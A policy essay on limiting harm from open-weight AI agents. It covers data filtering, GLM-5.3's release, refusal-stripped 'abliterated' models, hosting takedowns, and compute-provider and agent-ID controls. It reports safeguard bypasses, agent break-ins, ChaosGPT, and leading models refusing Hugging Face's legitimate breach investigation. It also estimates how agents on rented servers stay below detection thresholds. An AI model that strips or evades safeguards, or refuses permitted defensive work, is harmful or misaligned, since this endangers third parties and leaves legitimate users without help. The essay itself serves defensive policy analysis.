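The first operator needs specialist biology. Relatively few documents contain it, and they use distinctive vocabulary, so a word search finds most of them. The filter will also catch harmless papers. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* found 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The developer can accept this, because most users never ask about virology and the model is still good at everything else.

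The second operator needs an agent that can write a polite business email, work out who approves payments, keep track of replies and perhaps put up a convincing website. If a developer removed every description of invoice fraud from the training data, the agent could still do all of this, because it is ordinary office work. To prevent it, the developer would also have to remove business correspondence, and hardly anyone would want the resulting model.

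Harassment needs even less specialist knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report emerging evidence that filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

Hacking falls in between, because only some of the knowledge it requires is specialist. Jin and colleagues lowered Qwen3.5's score on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by less than two points. But these questions test what a model remembers, and the team didn't ask the reduced model to break into anything. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from nearly all the ordinary programming code. Deleting that module would leave an agent that can still read code, write scripts and run a server.

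Those skills would have been enough for much of what the known attackers did. BOSSAI's agents got into one database because it still had its default password. When Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 build an attack on Firefox, the model worked from a repair that Mozilla had just published, so its developer couldn't have filtered that text out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues also point out that strong coding skills are highly valuable for legitimate work, so a developer that removed them would lose a lot of business.

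### An agent can look things up

An agent with a web browser doesn't need to have learned information that it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models, with each question, the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the summaries, though they had known little without them. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences held up when the team also fine-tuned the models.

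O'Brien and colleagues add that a model contributes little if the operator could find the same information by searching for it. This is a reasonable point about chatbots, but it is weaker for agents, because the operator may want the agent to do the work and have no wish to learn the subject.

But the test was easy. Each answer was in a single paragraph that a non-expert could understand, whereas a real weapons project would require combining many sources and working out which ones are wrong. A model with no background in the subject should be bad at this. For example, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrongly said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

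Filtering training data can obstruct an operator whose plan depends on narrow scientific knowledge that is hard to find and hard to judge, especially if the operator lacks the expertise to restore that knowledge to the model. It works best against biological weapons and may work similarly well against chemical and nuclear weapons. It offers only some protection against hacking and very little against fraud or harassment.

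Filtering training data also does nothing about the agent's goals. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which a model gets from a small set of documents, from propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. They retested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. An agent given ChaosGPT's goals but no knowledge of virology could still pursue them by searching the web, as ChaosGPT did, or by doing something it already knew how to do, such as deleting a hospital's records.

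## Can developers and download sites keep the most dangerous models out of reach?

Filtering can remove specialist biology knowledge from a model, but it can't do much about hacking without making the model worse at programming. A developer whose new model turns out to be very good at hacking therefore has to decide whether to publish the weights. Once the weights are published, only the sites that host copies can control how easily people get them.

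### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can delete its download page or publish a safer version, but it can't delete or update the copies other people have made. This matters less with ordinary software, because an old version with a security flaw endangers the person running it, and most users want the update. A language model that is good at hacking endangers other people, so a harmful operator has good reason to keep the old version.

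The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. A download counter shows how many times people downloaded the file from one site, but not who they were or why they wanted it.

Even weights released to a limited group can leak to the public. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but people were already passing the file directly between their own computers. A developer that wants to restrict a model to trusted partners therefore has to keep the weights on machines it controls and let the partners use the model there.

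### The choices before release

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the weights of their best models and restrict who can use the most dangerous abilities. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model made for security work. OpenAI can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it.

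Withholding a model works until somebody else publishes a similar one. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists ten key open-weight releases since the start of 2025, nine of them from Chinese companies. An American developer that keeps its own weights private has little control over those releases.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. Such models probably can't be kept from bad actors for good, but a delay can still be useful, since defenders used the months after Mythos Preview's announcement to find thousands of flaws. In Uren's main example, an amateur broke into 14 companies using only closed models, so the case isn't evidence about whether withholding weights helps.

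A developer that wants to publish a model can first find out the most harm it could do if misused. This requires retraining a copy to be as dangerous as possible and testing that copy as well as the finished model, because a malicious operator will remove the finished model's refusals.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an adversary could make it. The company had planned to publish the weights in July, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, noting that the weights couldn't be withdrawn once published. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the main test. The researchers played an adversary with expert knowledge and a large computing budget. They trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the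 web. To improve its hacking, they had it practise on security puzzles while writing and running its own code.

The retrained copy still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. The copy was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025.

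This kind of test at least measures the right thing. But its result can go out of date, because people will keep finding better ways to train and equip a model they already have. Comparing each release with existing open-weight models also lets small increases accumulate. Ten successive releases that are each 5% more capable than the one before add up to a 63% improvement, though no single developer did anything that looked reckless. And the company that runs the test has a conflict of interest, because it usually wants to release the model.

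### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's service. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*, the company initially limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

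Z.ai publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who couldn't recall a Chinese lab doing this before and took it as a sign of growing sophistication. According to the article, Z.ai also added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is included when someone downloads the weights.

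Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations have to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. It also mentions that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back those of the main model.

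On 31 August, within days of the full release, a start-up began selling a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals. It advertised the model for offensive hacking and security testing, as 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes. The start-up kept some limits, such as a block on sexual content involving children. So any work Z.ai did in those two weeks to strengthen the refusals protected the model for only days after its full release.

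The two weeks may still have helped the partners who used them to look for flaws in their own software. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it, which often takes longer than two weeks.

Press accounts of the delay describe safety evaluations with outside partners, but not a test like OpenAI's on a copy retrained to do harm. Other organisations did some of this work later. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. In one set of Anthropic's tests, Stokel-Walker notes, a copy stripped of its safeguards complied with every harmful request. By then the weights had been public for about a month, so the results came too late to influence the release, though defenders could still take warning from them.

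### Who was right about GLM-5.3?

On 17 August, before GLM-5.3's weights were out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the model's launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic said in September that the threat had arrived. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people but could also benefit defenders.

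These tests show that GLM-5.3 can do dangerous work and will do it for almost anyone, but not that anyone has used it to cause serious harm. The comparison with Claude is less important than it looks, because even if Z.ai had matched Claude's resistance to clever prompts, an operator with the weights could have removed the refusals.

Lambert, who has worked on open models for years, replied in early October that the serious attacks hadn't come. Lambert thought the people warning about open weights had made a testable prediction that was on course to fail. On 30 October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October", Lambert collected examples of the predictions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout from the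 spread of such abilities "could be severe".

Lambert is right that some of the language was too strong. But the fact that GLM-5.3 did little damage in September is weak evidence for his claim that an open-weight Mythos would have been fine in April. By September, defenders had already had a head start with Mythos Preview, which may be part of the reason the damage was small.

October's troubles don't prove the case against open weights either. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, so disclosures would jump if they were working harder. Lambert interprets reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is doing its job, which is partly fair, but a rise in attacks would also overstretch them. Investigators can't attribute the hacks to open weights without knowing which model each attacker used, and often they don't know.

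One reassuring test result about open-weight models was soon outdated. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, couldn't use any of 41 browser flaws to run code of its choosing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result to suggest that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat, but GLM-5.3, also Chinese, did far better on exploit-building tests a month later.

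There is a case for open weights even if such models can do harm, and its best recent example comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into the site, its staff wanted an AI model to help investigate, but the leading American models refused. According to Axios, the staff used GLM-5.2 instead. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents this as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

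A closed model could have helped too, if its provider had already approved Hugging Face for security work. OpenAI's new access levels are meant for such organisations. But a company can't always predict that it will need approval, and a break-in is a bad time to apply. Running an open-weight model on the victim's own machines also keeps the evidence private, which matters if the logs contain passwords or customers' data.

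Access to closed models can disappear for other reasons. In June, after Amazon told the White House about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable, the government put export controls on both Fable and Mythos. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* explains that the rules covered all foreign nationals and were so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models. Customers regained access on 1 July. Defenders who relied on an open-weight model would have kept access throughout. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), considers the clearest argument for open models to be that they prevent a few organisations from holding too much power.

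*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that wide access favours defenders because they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. This is plausible for a large software company, but defenders also include schools with no security staff, which gain little from a powerful model that nobody there has time to use.

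Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models, where providers can watch and block them, but GTG-20006 and the amateur hacker both used closed models. If most attackers still prefer closed models, open weights are a smaller part of today's problem than Brockman implies, though private operations are underrepresented among the known cases.

Nearly everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers when a free model is nearly as good as theirs, and *When Guardrails Go Wrong* accuses closed developers of lobbying to hold back their open rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, and his company makes chips to run them on and is buying Hugging Face. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between its listing in January and late June, largely on excitement about GLM-5.2. The most useful statements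 are therefore the ones that go against the speaker's interests, such as Z.ai's admission that it can't control the weights, Anthropic's that GLM-5.3 also helps defenders, and Lambert's that the October attacks were worrying.

### What a download site can refuse to host

Hugging Face hosts most of the well-known open-weight models and thousands of altered copies. In May, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported more than 6,000 "abliterated" models on the site, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count of more than 6,500 in July also includes models with other labels, such as "uncensored". These counts reflect how popular the practice has become, but they are a poor measure of danger because one good altered copy of GLM-5.3 matters more than a thousand altered copies of small, old models.

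The site's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model whose refusals have been removed wasn't necessarily designed for those purposes, so it can be within the rules. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool just turns a model into "an answering machine".

In early October, Hugging Face took down a stripped GLM-5.3 whose name labeled it as a model for offensive hacking. Another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, with nearly the same name but without that label, stayed online. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and the uploader said the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other models openly advertised for attacks also stayed up, including one whose makers said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond when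 Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

A rule about intended purpose is easy to get around because the uploader writes the description. Someone who wants to keep a model online can call it a research tool, and it will be just as useful to a criminal. There is still a reason for the rule, since a total ban would also affect security researchers who use stripped models for honest work. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that the ethics professor Catherine Flick doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, would like a middle course that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all its limits.

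A site could also base its rule on what a model can do. For example, it could allow stripped copies of weak models but require a verified identity to download stripped copies of models that independent testers had found capable of serious attacks. The site would have to choose a threshold and keep testing, but uploaders couldn't escape the rule by rewording a description.

Removing the model from a large download site would put off some casual users, but not a group that could already afford the hardware to run it. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is different. Large sites matter more than they used to because the models are so big. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, so a copy takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and 5,000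 downloads would come to nearly four million gigabytes. Hugging Face pays for that traffic on behalf of its users. An uploader thrown off the site would have to pay for it or persuade other people to share the file between their own computers, as people did with LLaMA.

### CyberStrikeAI after its removal

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, tried a much more complete takedown in November. The target was its own product, CyberStrikeAI, which is a program rather than a model. It uses AI agents to test a network's defences, and its instructions told users to run it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. ThreatBook had bought the project in late September. Attackers were using it to automate break-ins, and Kaspersky found it in a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America.

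ThreatBook permanently removed the free version of CyberStrikeAI from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that users had by then made more than 1,300 copies, known as forks, and that independent forks were still available. ThreatBook therefore couldn't withdraw the free version, even though it owned the whole project.

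The removal cut attackers off from the original developers' improvements. It also means that anyone who downloads a copy from a stranger can't be sure what the stranger has added to it, a risk ThreatBook warned users about. But the copies still work, and other free programs do the same job. Security agencies in Italy and Switzerland had named several of those programs in warnings the week before.

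Police action against criminal services gives a rough idea of how long a takedown can help. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign against services that spread malicious software. One of its targets, Bumblebee, was back five months after police disrupted it in May 2024, and two others returned within three and six months. The disruption still forced criminals to spend time rebuilding and made them more suspicious of one another. A copied model should become available again much faster, because it doesn't depend on servers that police can seize. A takedown therefore helps most in the first hours, before many people have a copy.

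### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They have to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A developer of a model with systemic risk, open or closed, has to do adversarial testing, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

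The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per token for each weight in use. GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its weights for any one token, so a model of that design would reach the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens. That is a great deal of text, so a very capable open-weight model could fall just below the threshold.

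The Act doesn't forbid releasing open weights. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it calls for developers of the riskiest models to have safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they distribute the model. Ordinary refusal training wouldn't meet that standard. No Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can also ask them to withdraw or recall a model. A recall of open weights can't do much more than close the official download page.

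The rules for people who modify models are looser still. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Fine-tuning GLM-5.3 on a million tokens would use less than a ten-millionth of the one-third cutoff for a model at the 10²⁵ threshold. The rule makes sense for a small company adapting a model to answer customers' emails. But removing a model's refusals also takes very little computation, so someone who does that and shares the result will almost never count as the model's developer.

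In the United States, the federal government asks for even less. Under the Trump administration's voluntary framework, leading developers submit new models for safety checks before release, but 商傳媒 reported in September that the framework leaves out open models. No federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It covers both open and closed models and allows developers to release model weights.

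The strictest federal action so far, the June export controls, applied to two closed models that Anthropic could monitor and switch off. American export rules generally don't cover published technology, so the same approach wouldn't work on weights that anyone can download. Axios reported in August that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, fear that new rules could ban open models, perhaps by accident. They defend open source as a way of building technology in public view. That defence suits fully open projects better than GLM-5.3, because Z.ai published the model's weights but didn't disclose its training data. A ban could stop American companies from publishing weights and force Hugging Face to take down its copies, but Chinese developers could still publish from sites in China,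 and operators anywhere could keep the models they already have.

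## Can the companies that rent out computing power stop such operators?

Someone who downloads a copy of GLM-5.3 still needs a machine to run it on. Large models need scarce, expensive chips, and many users rent them from identifiable companies. If such a company checked its customers, it could turn a harmful operator away, or at least tell the police afterwards who the operator was.

The checks governments have considered would help the police more than the victims. They are aimed mainly at companies training huge new models, and running a finished model takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

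### Why regulators look at chips

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that regulators should use these companies, which they call compute providers, as intermediaries. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can find and count them, and their owner can stop someone from using them, which nobody can do once a model's weights are published. A few firms make most of the best chips, and far fewer providers have enough of them to train a leading model than there are banks in the world.

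The scheme is based on how banks run know-your-customer checks, keep records, report suspicious transfers and freeze accounts. A compute provider would first list which of its hardware set-ups could train a leading model. It would verify the identity of anyone who asked to use one and have them declare what they planned to do. It would then compare the declaration with technical data from its machines. If a customer claimed to be training several small models but the data suggested a single very large one, the provider would investigate, and might report the customer or cut off access.

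How much this reveals depends on what the provider can see. The first two columns below are based on Heim and colleagues, and the third applies their findings to a single harmful agent on a rented server.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals about one harmful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, card, internet address | Yes, but customers can fake much of it | Who rented the server, if the details are real |
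| Which chips the customer rented and for how long | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | That the server could run a large model |
| Power use and network traffic | Yes | Perhaps that it is running a model and not training one |
| How busy each chip is | At some providers | The same, in more detail |
| Code, data and prompts | No, by design | Which model it is and what it is doing |

Software can sometimes tell what kind of AI model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs, that told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt that this would hold up in a commercial data centre, and think that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer. Detecting a harmful agent poses a more basic problem, because a model planning a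 break-in does the same arithmetic as a model testing a company's own software. A provider can easily close an account once someone tells it that the account is harmful, but it can't currently identify a dangerous model by itself without looking at the customer's code or data.

### What the American proposal would have checked

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for companies that rent out servers. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains that the original worry was foreign hacking and had little to do with AI. Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American servers so that their attacks came from American internet addresses, on networks that the National Security Agency isn't allowed to monitor.

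Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a provider has to find out before opening an account whether the customer, and anyone who controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it, is American. If they all are, the remaining checks don't apply. A foreign customer has to give a name, a street address, an email address, a phone number, the place where they will use the service and their payment details, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet.

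The provider then verifies the customer's identity, with documents or another method. It logs the internet addresses the customer uses to manage the account, and keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Its written procedures have to set out when it will refuse, restrict or close an account whose owner it can't identify. Foreign companies that resell American computing power have to run the same checks. A provider that knows a reseller has not fixed its failings has 30 days to end the relationship.

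All of this applies no matter how little computing the customer buys, even in a free trial. A foreign operator renting one server would have had to go through every step, while an American operator would only have had to show that it was American.

A provider also has to report when a foreign customer pays to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. The department was to settle the technical conditions later, but the executive order behind this part of the rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The rule defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, so fine-tuning could count in principle, but running a finished model doesn't.

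Providers could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good programme for spotting abuse. They would look for red flags, such as suspicious identity documents, odd account activity or complaints from victims, and could respond by monitoring or suspending the account or calling the police. This might work better against a single harmful server than the identity check it replaces, because the provider would look at how an account is used as well as who opened it.

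The rule never took effect. The technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, in its entry *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the rule to two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI when he returned to office, as Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In* records. He had issued the other, on foreign hacking, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The identity checks might therefore be easier to revive than the reports on training, if the government were willing to overrule the cloud companies that opposed them. Critics cited by Heim and colleagues thought that checking every foreign customer would invade privacy and drive away business without stopping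 many hackers.

### One attack against a training threshold

Z.ai's smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, is a realistic choice for an operator with a modest budget. Vultr, which rents out servers, describes it as better than GLM-5.2, the model AISI tested in a simulated attack in July. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. A common type of server has eight Nvidia H100 chips with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so the model fits and leaves half the memory for the text its agents are working on. The full GLM-5.3, at about 750 gigabytes, needs two of these servers or one with newer chips.

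If a provider charges $3 an hour for each chip, the eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. That is a lot for a lone amateur but very little for a gang that extorts companies.

The computing involved is small. GLM-5.3-Flash uses only 18 billion of its weights for any one token, and running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight in use. An attempt at AISI's 32-step attack that used all 100 million tokens allowed would take

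$$2 \times (18 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{8} = 3.6 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

The 10²⁶ threshold is about 28 million times higher. The full GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights per token, which raises the figure to 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, but the threshold is still more than 12 million times higher.

Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at about a third of their top speed. One eight-chip server running at the same pace would need about 1,850 years, so a rule that uses this threshold to detect training would not detect a single agent running on such a server.

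### How many agents would stand out?

At that pace, the server could complete about 41 such attempts a day. The true number is probably much lower, because chips running a model spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At a tenth of that pace, the server would complete about four attempts a day. Making a thousand attempts a day would then take about 240 servers and cost nearly $140,000 a day. Few criminals can afford that, but the servers would have only about 3% as many chips as the training run that Heim and colleagues describe.

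A provider might notice such a customer because of its size, regardless of AI policy. A company with 2,000 chips in total would have no room for other customers, and would surely ask what this one's business was. A giant cloud company might treat it as a medium-sized account. An operator who rented ten servers from each of 24 providers would look ordinary to all of them unless they shared information about their customers.

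Governments could lower the threshold, but one low enough to catch a single server would also catch every company that runs its own chatbot. Heim and colleagues set theirs high so that ordinary customers would be left alone. They do suggest that rules on running models could consider other factors, such as whether the system has internet access and can act with little supervision. Both are typical of agents, but a provider can see only the internet traffic, which any website also produces. It would have to ask the customer about supervision, and the customer could lie.

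### Where the chips are, and who uses them from abroad

Congress has put more effort into keeping American chips out of China. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to check that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies involved, and location pings. With pings, a chip answers signals from servers in known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

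The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives said privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, favours pings backed by physical inspections. CSET's researchers expect these to produce useful leads on smugglers at a feasible but significant cost, and think the debate has paid too little attention to the shortcomings.

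The bill has a fair chance of passing soon. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to add it and two related measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed for the first time a group of chip bills that lawmakers want in that package (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Even if the bill passes, the requirement could take a year to start. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects to that delay and to the word "periodic" in the section on inspections, since a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips back in time.

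The bill would change very little for a harmful operator. A ping shows where a chip is but not what it is running, so a chip in a licensed data centre in Frankfurt would pass every check even if it were running a model stripped of its safeguards.

The Remote Access Security Act comes closer to the problem because it deals with renting. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, points out that current export law doesn't explicitly cover the use of a controlled chip over the internet. A foreign company that can't buy a chip may therefore still be able to rent one. The bill would let the government control remote access as it controls exports. It has passed the House, but Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* shows no action since the bill reached the Senate on 13 January 2026, and it isn't among the three measures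 in the defence bill. If it became law, the government could make providers refuse particular foreign customers, but it would first have to know who they were. The unfinished 2024 rule was meant to provide that information.

### Ways round the provider

An operator who owns the hardware doesn't need a provider. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum memory for the full model at 217 gigabytes after compression to a little over two bits per weight instead of eight. Compression this heavy usually makes a model worse, but some desktop workstations have enough memory to run the result. They would be slow, which is tolerable if the agent can work through the night. BOSSAI's operator also got by on limited hardware.

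Other operators can rent computing power abroad. The American proposal covered American providers and their resellers, and Heim and colleagues warn that a country acting alone would push malicious customers towards places with less scrutiny. They suggest a club of countries that could buy the best chips only if their providers checked customers. International standards against money laundering work similarly, because banks in countries that ignore them risk losing easy access to the American banking system. Such a club would need strong control over chip exports to the whole world. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have provided that control, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports.

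Someone who steals an account doesn't need to pass any check, because the real owner already has. Unlike the provider of a closed model, a company that only rents out servers can't read the thief's requests. It might still notice a login from a new country or the sudden rental of expensive chips, and the victim will eventually notice the bill. The 2024 proposal's log of internet addresses would have helped here.

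Privacy is the hardest of these gaps to close. Heim and colleagues reject letting providers read the code and data of their customers, who include hospitals, banks, and AI companies whose models a rival might want to copy. They hope instead to use confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip keeps the work secret even from the provider but lets the customer prove selected facts about it, such as that they ran a particular safety test. An honest developer may be glad to provide such proof, but a harmful operator would use the secrecy and prove nothing. Providers could require everyone to prove that they were running an approved model, but then anyone renting a server for AI would need approval for their model, including researchers who had built their own.

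### Companies that run the model for their customers

An operator can also pay a model host by the token instead of renting a server. Unlike a company that only rents out servers, a host can see the prompts and refuse them. Heim and colleagues leave hosting services out of their scheme. The 2024 proposal probably left them out too, because it covered services on which customers can run software they choose.

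Paying a hosting company by the token is cheap enough to tempt a harmful operator. SiliconFlow's *GLM-5.3* lists the full model at $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, with a discount to $0.26 for text the model has read recently. At those prices, 100 million tokens cost between $26 and $440. An agent rereads its history at every step, so the bill for one attack is likely to be nearer the bottom of that range. Renting a server at $24 an hour would cost more than $440 within a day.

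The customer gives up some control in return. SiliconFlow doesn't offer fine-tuning for GLM-5.3, so a customer there can't train out the model's refusals. Anthropic's tests showed that those refusals are weak, but the host can add its own filters, which the customer can't remove either.

It is hard to find out which hosts verify their customers, screen prompts or keep logs, because no one seems to have published a comparison. The licence for GLM-5.3 requires little of them. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that only companies with yearly revenue above $10 billion need a security review before offering the model to outside customers. That exempts nearly every small host, and the few companies above that threshold probably have the best security teams already.

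Hosts don't always watch their own models closely, as the 53-hour swap at Prime Intellect showed. A host could catch a swap like that by sending its own model a few plainly harmful requests every hour and raising an alarm if the model complies. This costs almost nothing and doesn't require reading anyone's prompts.

Hosts could reasonably take more precautions with the models that are best at hacking. They could identify the customers who use them, keep logs for a few weeks and refuse to serve stripped copies to people they can't identify. Some honest customers would object on privacy grounds, but they could rent a server instead. A harmful operator could do the same, but would then have to set up and maintain the model and pay for the server even when it was idle. That might have been too much work for the amateur who left nearly everything to Claude.

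### Following the money

Providers and hosts already check how customers pay, to make sure they get paid. The 2024 proposal would have required them to record the customer's card, account or wallet. It listed "allowing only certain trusted methods of payment" as one possible response to a red flag.

Payment by bank card strengthens a provider's own identity check, because the bank has normally verified the cardholder too. If the server is later used in an attack, the police can also ask the bank about the customer. Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody has linked to a person doesn't help identify the customer. Payment checks also don't help much against a front company with a real bank account, or a thief who charges the bill to a victim.

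Companies that rent out computing power could matter more if an operator leaves an agent to run by itself. Agents had trouble with identity checks in AISI's RepliBench tests, and they can't go to a bank in person. To pay for its server, an agent would have to keep using its operator's card, steal one or use cryptocurrency. If the bank blocks the operator's card, the server stops at the end of the period already paid for.

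Providers can decide how far in advance customers may pay. At $24 an hour, an operator could prepay for a year on one server for about $210,000, then disappear and leave the agent running. If the provider let unverified customers pay for no more than a month at a time, the agent or an accomplice would have to make a new payment every month, and the provider could review the account each time.

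## Would requiring agents to identify themselves expose the harmful ones?

An operator who owns the hardware, or gets past the checks of the company that rents it out, still needs the agent to use websites, banks and telephone networks run by others. These services could ask every agent for an agent ID, a verifiable credential that links it to a responsible person or organisation.

A harmful operator won't volunteer to give its agent an ID. Supporters of IDs can reply that the agent would then stand out for lacking one, but this is true only if nearly all honest agents carry IDs and few harmful ones use stolen or borrowed IDs. The web in 2026 is a long way from meeting those conditions.

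### What an ID contains

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. One instance of a model may be planning a holiday while another runs a scam, so a website needs to tell them apart. The ID would name the system and the instance, and give facts a stranger might want before dealing with the agent, such as safety tests of the model, past incidents, and the IDs of any other agents that this one created.

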